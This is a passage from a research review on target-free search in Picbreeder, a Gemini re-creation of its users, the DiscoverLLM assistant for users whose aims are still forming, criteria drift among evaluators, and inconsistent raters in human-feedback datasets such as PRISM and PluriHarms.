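Later work gives reasons to doubt that. In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney replaced pixel error with a measure that compares pictures through the internal features of a trained vision network, which is closer to how people judge similarity. NEAT produced simple, blurry pictures with pixel error, but usually found the right general shape with the perceptual measure. Adding gradient descent, which adjusts all the connection strengths to reduce the error, raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.62, and adding finer-grained inputs raised it to 0.71. They scored the results with the same measure that had guided the search, which biases the scores in the method's favour, and they report no success rate that can be compared with the 2011 one. Still, the better similarity measure seems to have helped.

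Another possible cause is that the search discards everything that doesn't yet resemble the target. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, tried algorithms that keep a large collection of good but different candidates. These did far better than plain objective-based search at matching pictures that users had evolved. They also had a target, so having one can't be the whole problem. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from deliberately preserving variety. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that most studies compare such algorithms with a search for a single objective, and few with a search for several objectives at once.

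The most direct challenge came from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), which Stanley co-wrote with Kumar, Clune and others. They trained a network to draw the Skull by gradient descent and got an effectively identical copy. They first had to rearrange the users' network into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on the original wiring. So the Skull can be reached as a target, at least by a method that starts with a suitable network.

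But the copy's internal structure was very different. Changing one connection in the users' network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing any connection in the trained copy distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder pictures. This supports the 2011 claim that aiming at a target produces a messier network. However, the users' network had also grown piece by piece, while the copy had its full size from the start, and that alone might explain some of the difference.

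### One skull among thousands of pictures

Even with better formulas, the comparison would have a problem, because Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after users had found them. Users could succeed by reaching any recognisable picture, while the algorithm had to reach a particular one, such as the Skull. Suppose there are 10,000 recognisable pictures, and a line of descent has a one in 100,000 chance of ending at any particular one. It will then reach a recognisable picture about 10% of the time, but the Skull only once in 100,000 tries.

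The figure of 74 generations also leaves out the lines of descent that led to other pictures. Secretan and colleagues count over 140,000 generations behind the pictures on the site. At 15 per generation, that is about 2.1 million candidates, roughly half of what a single automated run examined. The 20 automated runs together examined far more and still found no skull, but the gap between the human and automated searches is much narrower than 1,110 candidates against 4.5 million.

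Woolley and Stanley anticipated part of this objection. They accept that NEAT found the Skull only once and showed no tendency to find it again. They reply that the real result is the whole collection, with its faces, dolphins, planets and insects, and that natural evolution never produces the same organism twice either. They add that people who came to Picbreeder with a particular picture in mind often found it frustrating, and that re-evolving the Skull by hand is virtually impossible. This is a reasonable defence of Picbreeder, but it gives up the head-to-head comparison. If people can't produce the Skull on purpose either, the experiment shows that this image is hard to reach as a target, but it is much weaker evidence on whether searching without a target is better in general.

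The experiment also introduced a target and removed the person at the same time. Woolley and Stanley's next study, *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2013), happens to separate these changes, because people had a clear goal but still made the choices. Six people familiar with evolutionary algorithms bred controllers to get a simulated robot through a maze. They chose promising behaviours from a grid of 12 and could request a batch of new ones from novelty search, an algorithm that rewards candidates for doing something new.

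On the harder maze, a formula that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in only four of 30 runs, because it kept sending robots into dead ends. All 30 human-guided runs succeeded, after 7,481 candidates on average and only about 32 human choices. Novelty search alone needed 33,320 candidates. Because people could see the whole maze, the researchers also tried a formula that rewarded progress along the correct route, which needed 26,954. Having a goal did no obvious harm when people were choosing, since a person can accept a detour. But mazes are easy to read, and people may be worse at guessing which blob could become a butterfly.

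### Gemini takes over the picking

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) re-created the site with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts pictures as well as text, in place of its users. In each session the model started from a published picture or from scratch, picked parents from grids of 15 for 20 generations, then published one picture. Separate copies of the model rated the growing archive from 1 to 5. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated every setting with six random seeds.

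The model was less free than the original users. Its instructions were to evolve pictures that "resemble familiar real-world objects", which is a broad goal. The session length was also fixed, because when the model could decide for itself when to publish, it published almost at once, and often published near-copies.

Earle and colleagues measured how closely the best-matching picture in the archive depicted each of 1,824 everyday nouns. They also measured the archive's spread, once from the pictures and once from captions that Gemini wrote for them. To measure spread, a program selected 100 pictures that were far apart and calculated how large a circle around each had to be for the circles to cover the whole archive. Higher numbers are better on all three measures.

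| Setting | Match to nouns | Visual spread | Caption spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (one earlier turn in memory) | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| 25% of picks random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| 50% of picks random | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| 100% of picks random | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| Ten turns in memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| Twenty turns, plus a request for novelty | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 |
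| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

By default, the model's archive was barely more varied than one built from random choices, and it was full of small variations on the same few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. The human archive did better on all three measures.

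To add noise, the researchers gave each selection step a fixed probability of using a random action instead of the model's choice. The action was a random choice of parent, a random change of settings, or both. The model still chose which published picture to start from and did the rating, so it had some influence even at "100% random".

Replacing a quarter of the choices with random picks raised both measures of spread by only 3% to 4%, but that closed about a third of the visual gap to the human archive and more than half of the caption gap. With half the picks random, the match to nouns fell by only 0.002, with a standard error of about 0.001. Random error of this kind does little harm when the next grid offers another chance to choose well, and it can even help by leading a picker away from a favourite. However, the pictures became less sharp as the noise increased.

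Memory had a less regular effect. With no memory of earlier turns, the model published duplicates. Including one earlier turn prevented much of this duplication, but with ten turns the archive became narrower than a random one in both pictures and captions. Several of the ten-turn runs produced many near-photorealistic soda-can lids seen from above. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the researchers' project page, shows one run in which lids filled the entire top-rated list, each with a perfect 5. Those ratings came from copies of the same model, which had no memory of the picking but presumably had the same preferences. Nobody retrained the model during a run, so the narrowing came from the model repeatedly choosing similar pictures, not from the loss of diversity that can occur when developers retrain a generator on its own selected pictures.

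The spread recovered when the model had all twenty turns in memory. But in that setting the researchers also told it to explain how each publication differed from the archive and to avoid redundant pictures, so the improvement may have come from those instructions.

Variety among the pickers helped most. Earle and colleagues gave each session a personality from a list written by another Gemini model, such as a bored teenager trying to break the system. Ten personalities made little difference, partly because each could keep building on its own earlier pictures. One looking for the red of terracotta clay published a series of almost identical red swatches. With 1,000 personalities, caption spread slightly exceeded the human figure. A picker would then rarely find its own earlier work among the 100 archive pictures on offer, so it had to build on somebody else's.

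That result is less impressive than it looks, because between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these large-cast archives were dense patterns that a person can't interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that they work like adversarial images, which a model confidently classifies as something people don't see in them. Gemini both picked the pictures and wrote the captions, so a pattern it misread in one role could easily raise the score in the other.

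Human lineages also made bigger jumps. One car that users bred descended from a face, by way of an eye and a frog. A car that Gemini bred descended from a bird-like shape, by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro and kept picking mushrooms.

### Success without a target

A gait search succeeds when it finds a setting that the wearer keeps preferring. Picbreeder has no comparable test of success, and convergence would be a bad sign, as the can lids suggest. Secretan and colleagues define the aim as accumulating pictures that interest at least one user. This avoids averaging conflicting tastes, but it is easy to satisfy because anyone who publishes a picture presumably found it interesting.

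The pictures did not steadily improve when judged by other people's ratings, which are a more demanding test. The correlation between a picture's rating and its total number of generations was only 0.088. Most top-rated pictures had parents outside the top-rated group, which fits the stepping-stone argument. But a picture needed at least three ratings to enter that group and the average picture received 1.37, so some good parents probably had too few ratings to qualify.

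Whether anyone builds on a picture may be a better sign. On average, 0.27 users branched from each published picture, compared with 1.09 for each top-rated one. This measure needs no target or agreement about taste, but it favours pictures the site displays prominently, and top-rated pictures appeared on the front page.

Automatic measures of diversity avoid that problem, but they reward noise. Measures of recognisability can instead reward repetition. Earle and colleagues tried one that averaged how strongly each picture resembled any noun, and found that an archive could score well by repeating a single good picture. They suggest bringing people back as judges.

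People sometimes find a target partway through. *Limbomorphs* (Alvarez and Levin, 2026) describes Gifbreeder, an animated descendant of Picbreeder that adds time to the network's inputs and produces three-second loops. It was meant as an art tool, and its first patterns were abstract. Then some began to look like swimming or crawling creatures, which neither researcher had expected. From then on, they bred families of creatures from each one they found.

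Changes of purpose like this make drift hard to identify. Moving away from what people want is a fault when they want something in particular, as an exoskeleton wearer does. But Stanley wanted an alien only until he saw wheels, and a system that had learned that preference and kept steering towards an alien would have served him worse than one that let the picture change.

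## An assistant for people who do not yet know what they want: DiscoverLLM

People who write with a chatbot can also find out what they want partway through, as Picbreeder's users did. Suppose someone asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal, which feels wrong, but they can't say why. The chatbot asks what tone they would like, and they don't know. It then writes a very emotional draft, which is too much, and a milder one, which is too distant. After several more attempts, they realise they want an essay that reveals something personal but holds back the emotion.

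Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *DiscoverLLM* to explain why clarifying questions often fail. Such questions work when the user has an answer and just hasn't mentioned it, but a user who doesn't have an answer yet needs something to react to. Kim and colleagues trained language models to provide it.

### A simulated user with hidden aims

Nobody can observe how far a real user's aims have formed, so the researchers built simulated users whose aims were known. Each was based on a finished work, such as a story posted on Reddit, a news article or a drawing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the specific requirements that the work met, made them more general step by step and arranged the results in trees. One branch might lead from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet" and then to "includes a cat". A typical work had about 27 aims in five or six trees.

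At the start, the simulated user has discovered only a few of the most general aims. A more specific aim becomes available once the user has discovered the one above it. If I is the set of aims discovered so far and R(I) the set now available, then after each reply

new I = I ∪ {aims in R(I) that the reply asks about or satisfies}

Gemini 3 Flash judges which aims the reply has reached and writes the user's next message, which can state only aims the user has already discovered. A user who has discovered "pet" but not "cat" can't answer "What kind of pet?" But a poem about a cat or the question "Would you like a cat?" would lead the user to discover "cat".

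Near misses also help, since people narrow down what they want by seeing what they don't want. Each aim has a random threshold between 0 and 1, and each near miss counts 0.25 towards it. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. Poems about a dog and a rabbit add up to 0.5, so a third near miss would move the aim to an intermediate state, in which the user can hint at it vaguely. Further near misses can complete the discovery.

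Each reply earns one point for every newly discovered aim, minus a penalty for length. In most of the training, the formula was

reward = aims discovered − min(0.001 × tokens beyond 250, 1)

where tokens are words or parts of words. A 650-token reply that leads to two discoveries scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

The training data came from conversations in which two OpenAI models replied at every turn, GPT-4o mini with no special instructions and GPT-4.1 with instructions to explore. Each conversation continued from the higher-scoring reply, so every turn was a paired comparison with the simulated user in place of a human judge.

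Kim and colleagues used these conversations to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to imitate the winning replies, then applied direct preference optimisation to the pairs of winning and losing replies. For Qwen, they added a stage of online training on the rewards for its own replies. GPT-4.1 wrote the winning reply in 73% of the creative-writing turns, so the small models may have improved partly by imitating a stronger model.

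### Variety, refinement and results

An assistant for undecided users has to offer several options while their aim is vague and refine one draft once the aim is specific. Refining can also lead to discoveries, because specific aims become available only after general ones. Untrained Qwen offered little variety. In creative writing, 91% of its three-turn sequences consisted entirely of single drafts or revisions. Supervised fine-tuning alone pushed it too far the other way, and 43% of its sequences consisted entirely of multiple options or questions. Later training stages produced a more even mix.

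The researchers tested the models in five-turn conversations based on 100 new works per task. The discovery score is the percentage of aims that the simulated user discovered, excluding aims discovered with every model or with none. The baselines were the untrained models, the same models prompted to help users discover their aims, and CollabLLM, an earlier version of Llama trained mainly to ask clarifying questions.

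| Model and task | Untrained | Prompted | CollabLLM | DiscoverLLM, first two stages | DiscoverLLM, with online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 37.7 | 37.3 | 42.4 | – |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 49.0 | – |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 51.6 | – |
| Qwen, creative writing | 35.2 | 39.0 | – | 44.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 40.7 | 41.3 | – | 47.5 | 48.2 |
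| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 47.0 | – | 42.6 | 48.7 |

The two-stage version beat every baseline in four of the six settings, tied in one and did worse in another. Kim and colleagues report improvements of over 10%, but they take the best of three or four trained versions in each setting, which somewhat inflates that figure. The lead doesn't seem to depend on one simulator. When they replaced Gemini with a GPT or Claude model, the Llama version still scored 6% to 9% above its best baseline.

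Discovering an aim was also easier than satisfying it. In the final works, even the best versions satisfied only 33% to 39% of the most specific aims, not counting those that no model satisfied.

A language model also rated how interactive each assistant was. In creative writing, it gave Llama 92 out of 100 after supervised fine-tuning alone and 33 after both stages, although the second version led to slightly more discoveries. Such a judge rates an assistant highly for constantly offering options, even when the options don't help users work out what they want.

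In an online test, 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with untrained Qwen, prompted Qwen or DiscoverLLM. Of those who used untrained Qwen, 80% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 72% for prompted Qwen and 84% for DiscoverLLM. If the groups were equal in size, DiscoverLLM's lead over untrained Qwen was one person, 21 out of 25 compared with 20. Participants also rated their finished writing higher with DiscoverLLM and tended to finish sooner. Some wrote that it had "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming or a bit standardised.

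### Did the assistant find the aim or supply it?

The simulated user's aims are fixed before the conversation starts. If the hidden tree leads to a restrained essay, a comic draft can't change that. A real person who sees a good comic draft first might decide they want comedy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some users may construct their aims entirely through the interaction, "giving the assistant greater influence over what intents form", and say they model only the discovery of aims that already exist.

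The preferences of users who do not yet know what they want would depend on what they are shown, like those of survey respondents who form a view while answering. *DimSteer* (2026) summarises the psychologist Paul Slovic as arguing that people often form preferences in context, from the options and trade-offs they meet.

DiscoverLLM's training neither rewards nor punishes steering the user, since the simulated user can't be steered. A narrow range of options could still steer real people, because someone who forms an aim by looking at options can only draw on the ones the assistant shows them. The researchers found that the models' options often lacked variety.

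Kim and colleagues checked a related assumption, that users don't abandon an aim once they have discovered it. Only four of the 75 real conversations contained a true reversal, such as a change from fantasy to something "grounded in reality". This supports the simulator's rule that aims only accumulate, but it doesn't show that the aims existed beforehand, because a person who has adopted the assistant's idea also has no particular reason to reverse it.

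Later work has kept the hidden target. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that shopping assistants should help people construct preferences. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and everyone needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any written preference counted, so these figures don't show whether the examples revealed a taste or created one.

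For their benchmark, Saracay and colleagues simulated shoppers who each had one target item and never changed a preference once it had formed. Even with this simplification, none of the five models they tested led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out in five turns.

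Two other simulators also fix the answer in advance. In *AcCoRD* (2026), simulated users reveal some preferences only when the assistant mentions the relevant feature. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) lets the user's request change during the conversation, but works backwards from a final request chosen in advance. Researchers probably keep using a fixed answer because it makes automatic scoring possible.

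### Why satisfaction can't settle it

Discovery and steering can feel the same to the user, who in both cases sees an option, recognises it as right, asks for more of it and is pleased with the result. Choosing an option can also strengthen the preference for it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews studies in which people valued an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as they are for the people DiscoverLLM is meant to help.

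Asking users where an idea came from doesn't help much. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought up solutions to problems and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes alone. A week later, they tried to recall which ideas they had come up with using the chatbot. When the chatbot had helped with the idea but the person had written the sentence alone, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower than for unaided work. Someone who would otherwise be right 95% of the time would then be right about half the time. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

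Wu's participants rarely noticed the swapped chatbot answers. A false memory of a choice can even affect later choices, as it did in earlier swap experiments with pictures of faces, which Wu cites.

A randomised experiment could measure how much the assistant steers people's tastes. Everyone would start with the same request for an essay. The assistant would show a random half of them restrained drafts early on and the other half comic ones, then let everyone finish their essay. A week later, everyone would choose between a restrained and a comic essay on a new topic. Random assignment makes the two groups' original tastes similar on average, so if the assistant had only helped people discover those tastes, both groups should choose restrained essays about equally often. If 65% of the first group and 45% of the second did so, the 20-point gap would be a lasting effect of the early drafts.

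The second stage is essential because people with fixed but hidden tastes could also finish with different essays, if some of them never saw the kind they would have liked best. Kim and colleagues randomised which assistant people used, not which options they saw, so we can't answer the question from their study.

Even this experiment would measure only an average effect, so users couldn't learn from it whether the assistant had steered them individually. It also wouldn't show that the influence was bad, since a good writing teacher changes people's tastes too. Kanwal and Tran accept that some influence is unavoidable and want developers to measure and limit it. One of their tests is whether people endorse the change on reflection.

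### Criteria drift

People's standards can also change while they are judging outputs for somebody else's use. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. It can happen even if the system's outputs stay the same.

In the study, nine professionals with experience building language-model products used EvalGen, a tool for creating automatic checks on a model's outputs. GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known people, organisations or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The participants graded some of the results thumbs-up or thumbs-down and chose criteria for the checks, thinking aloud for up to 40 minutes. EvalGen then selected the checks that best matched their grades.

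Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike".

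Some of these changes look more like discovery, and others more like steering. Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake would probably have agreed beforehand that it was a mistake. Relaxing the proper-noun rule is more worrying, because the model's usual behaviour became part of the standard for judging it. Refusing to change is also risky. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades.

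Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since new outputs can always raise new questions. They suggest letting people revise criteria and grades together, and asking them to grade again when the outputs change. Their evidence comes from nine people working on one task for less than an hour, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how common it is.

A much larger study has since found that standards changed over months. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can pick a winner, declare a tie or say both answers are bad. The researchers used only models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024.

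For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same network address, which the site uses to identify voters, so new, harsher voters can't fully explain the rise. The records don't include the questions people asked. Chen and colleagues adjusted for labels of difficulty and subject, but people may still have asked harder questions in ways the labels missed.

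The choice between the two answers was much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is a reason to prefer paired comparisons to thumbs-up buttons, since a thumbs-down in 2024 may reflect a higher standard than one in 2023. Chen and colleagues removed most of the change by using votes on other, unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become, then subtracting that amount. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

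The voters became stricter, while two of Shankar's participants became more lenient. Both changes fit the idea that people judge an output partly against the other outputs they have seen.

### Showing options to people who have already decided

Asking people to react to outputs has become a very common way of finding out what they want. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. They sorted the gaps in users' requests into three kinds:

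- **Underconstrained:** the user has left a detail open and any reasonable choice will do.
- **Underexpressed:** the user has a specific answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it.
- **Indeterminate:** the user has no answer yet but would accept some options and reject others.

In most cases of each kind, the system produced candidates or some other draft for the user to react to. Ram and colleagues don't give percentages. Their sample consists of research systems for creative work, where this approach is especially natural, so the result may not hold for AI products in general.

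They object that designers fall back on this method for everyone, even people whose aims are already clear. Generating candidates is easy, so systems show candidates instead of letting users describe what they want. One of the systems, VIVID, generates four dialogues for a teacher, who picks the one closest to the teaching aim they already had. If none fits, the selection step gives the teacher no way to supply one that does.

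Ram and colleagues also describe "candidate steering", in which the user's aim comes from the options on offer and different options would have produced a different aim. The randomised experiment above would measure this effect. They recommend recording whether the user or the system introduced each part of an aim, which few of the systems do. Such a record would make up for users' poor memories, though it couldn't show whether someone already leaned towards an idea that the system introduced.

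They suggest that systems should show varied candidates to undecided people and check their interpretation with people who have decided. DiscoverLLM's mix of variety and refinement is a step in this direction. But almost none of the systems in the review distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment, so they treat a user who says "maybe something funnier" the same as one who has made up their mind.

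## Raters who contradict themselves: two feedback datasets re-examined

Datasets of human feedback rarely show how firmly raters held their views. A rater who thought hard about an answer and one who moved a slider only because the form required it both leave a number. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to tell such raters apart by finding people who had judged the same thing twice. Developers seldom show a rater the same output again, so the researchers had to look for repeats and near-repeats in two public datasets.

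The first dataset, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), is the source of the conversation about South Africa's president. It contains 68,371 scores from 8,011 conversations. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot, giving 15,000 ratings.

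Both datasets contain scores, while RLHF usually relies on paired comparisons. A rater can score an answer 70 one day and 50 the next but prefer it to the alternative both times, so contradictory scores don't always mean contradictory choices.

### From no opinion to a settled one

Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum that runs from non-attitudes through constructed preferences to genuine ones, which reveal the most about what a rater values even if they aren't fully settled. The researchers add a category for failures of the task itself, such as a rater who didn't read the answer. Their PRISM examples show one person scoring identical text more than once:

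| Kind of answer | What the person rated | Scores | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
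| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be good | 63, 85 | Use it for training |

The categories draw on older research. The classic evidence for non-attitudes comes from Converse's surveys, which repeated the same political questions. The standard experiment on constructed preferences is from 1971. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, then put a higher price on the second bet, which is known as a preference reversal. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested the effect of question wording by asking people to choose a response to a disease threatening 600 lives. They found that 72% chose the safe option when it was described as "saving" 200 people, but 22% did when it was described as 400 people dying.

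Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests for feedback data:

- Repeat an item later. Unrelated scores suggest a non-attitude.
- Reword an item without changing its meaning. A large change suggests a constructed preference.
- Swap the order of the candidates. A changed choice suggests that the rater was answering carelessly.
- Ask about several items that involve the same value. Unrelated answers suggest that the rater has no coherent position on it.

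Two scores on a 100-point scale count as consistent if they are within about 15 points of each other. None of the tests would detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". Repeating items would also miss preference cycles, since a rater can give the same circular answers twice.

### Identical answers and similar requests

In PRISM, the researchers report that 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. A robustness check in the same paper puts the share at 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, using the same similarity threshold. The larger pool may include different models' answers to the same question, which people have good reason to score differently.

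Even among the 136 pairs, only 65 had identical answers. In 44 of those 65, the answers came from the same model, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference.

These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They classified a case as a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like fell into that category, almost by definition. They also examined only cases with conflicting scores, so the 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves.

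The rating screen may have caused some of the contradictions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model, and two identical answers could have appeared side by side. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, usually next to one above 90. A slider left untouched in the middle would produce that score, although a rater could also have chosen it. The task took 70 minutes on average, so most repeats were probably much closer together than Converse's.

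PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs with similar wording. In 240 of 673 cases (35.7%), one person's scores for the two requests differed by at least 15 points. But the researchers considered only three of the pairs equivalent. They judged one request in each of the other four to be worse, for example because it asked for more graphic detail about cruelty to a cat. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater gave the worse request the higher score, as the researchers thought they should.

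The three equivalent pairs are a better test. In 16.7% of those cases, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels.

Two of these pairs had similar rates of large differences, but the gap between the average scores was much larger in one pair. For two questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, as random errors would. For the reactor requests, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters wouldn't remove that 15-point difference.

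The two reactor requests may not be equivalent, so wording, though the obvious explanation for the shift, may not be the right one. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and their final set could include two versions of the same request. If the reactor requests were such a pair, they were probably written to differ in harm, and the raters may have noticed that difference.

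Choice blindness experiments test how firmly people hold their preferences without asking the same question twice. The experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and sees whether they notice. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps in the original experiment, which used pictures of faces, and between a third and a half in later experiments on moral and political attitudes, where they presumably already had views. In Wu's own experiment with chatbot answers, they noticed 9%. However, 40% of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who described the manipulation afterwards but hadn't objected to any swap at the time.

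### Removing the less consistent half

Ghafouri and colleagues also wanted to know whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict. Seven pairs are too few for that, so they used a different measure. Language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

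A value near 0 means the rater scored everything in the theme alike. A value near 1 means the scores varied as much as those in a random set, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

They then split the raters at the median inconsistency. The more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. To see the effect on labels, they repeatedly drew five raters and called a request harmful if most scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

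Both headline figures overstate the filter's effect. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Using only the more consistent half reversed 17 of 150 labels, or 11.3%. The 18.6% seems to include another 11 reversed by using only the less consistent half. Li and colleagues had also chosen mostly borderline requests, whose labels reverse easily. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would change with a random half of the raters, which would be the natural comparison.

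The one-sided gap still needs explaining. Random error alone would normally make the inconsistent raters too harsh about as often as too lenient, so removing them would barely change the average. With a 13-point gap, the result depends on whose ratings the developer keeps.

Carelessness can still produce a gap in one direction, because the scale has ends. Suppose a request deserves a score of 80, and a rater answers at random a quarter of the time. Random answers average 50, so this rater's average is 72.5 (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50). If most requests deserve scores above 50, careless raters will look lenient.

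More seriously, the measure doesn't detect self-contradiction. Suppose there are two themes, each with five requests ranging from mild to severe. A rater who gives every request in the first theme 90 and every request in the second 30 has an inconsistency of 0. Another rater, who scores the requests in each theme 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to severity, has an inconsistency of about 1.1, which is worse than random, even if they would give exactly the same scores a week later. The filter would keep the first rater, who scored by theme, and remove the second, who scored by severity.

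The same measure could make strict raters look consistent. They score many requests in serious themes close to 100, so their scores within those themes can't vary much, while their scores for harmless requests keep their overall variance high. The negative correlation may therefore partly reflect how the measure works rather than a link between firm opinions and strictness.

### Agreeing with others and with oneself

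Most feedback projects measure agreement between raters because they don't have the same rater judge the same comparison twice. The early figures below come from OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The newer ones come from *Safe RLHF* (2023) and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research proposals. The table's figures for raters' agreement with themselves come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) and *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues' follow-up to PRISM.

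| Whose verdicts | Type of choice | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers and hired raters, 2019 | Best of four summaries | 46% |
| OpenAI's hired raters, 2020 | Better of two summaries | 72% |
| OpenAI's training raters, 2022 | Better of two answers | 72.6% |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, 2022 | Better of two answers | About 63% |
| Crowdworkers, 2023 | Better of two answers overall | 61.7% |
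| Two people judging research proposals, 2026 | Better of two, or a tie | 44% |
| The same person three days later, 2026 | Better of two, or a tie | 68.0% |
| The same person's ratings and ranking, 2026 | Favourite of four models | 68.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would produce 25% agreement on the best of four and 50% on the better of two. The two people who agreed 44% of the time gave opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one saw a tie and the other didn't. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement) for three raters who judged 400 pairs of answers about dementia care.

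The three-day test was small, with ten people and 75 comparisons. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, so these raters seem to have had real but often weak preferences.

The PRISM follow-up found a similar mix of firm and unstable views, which suggests that people can have stable principles and still be unsure which of several answers fits them best. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned, and 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. It is easy to say yes to that question, though, and almost half made edits when given the chance. When the same people rated four models and ranked them in the same sitting, the two methods produced the same favourite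 only 68.8% of the time.

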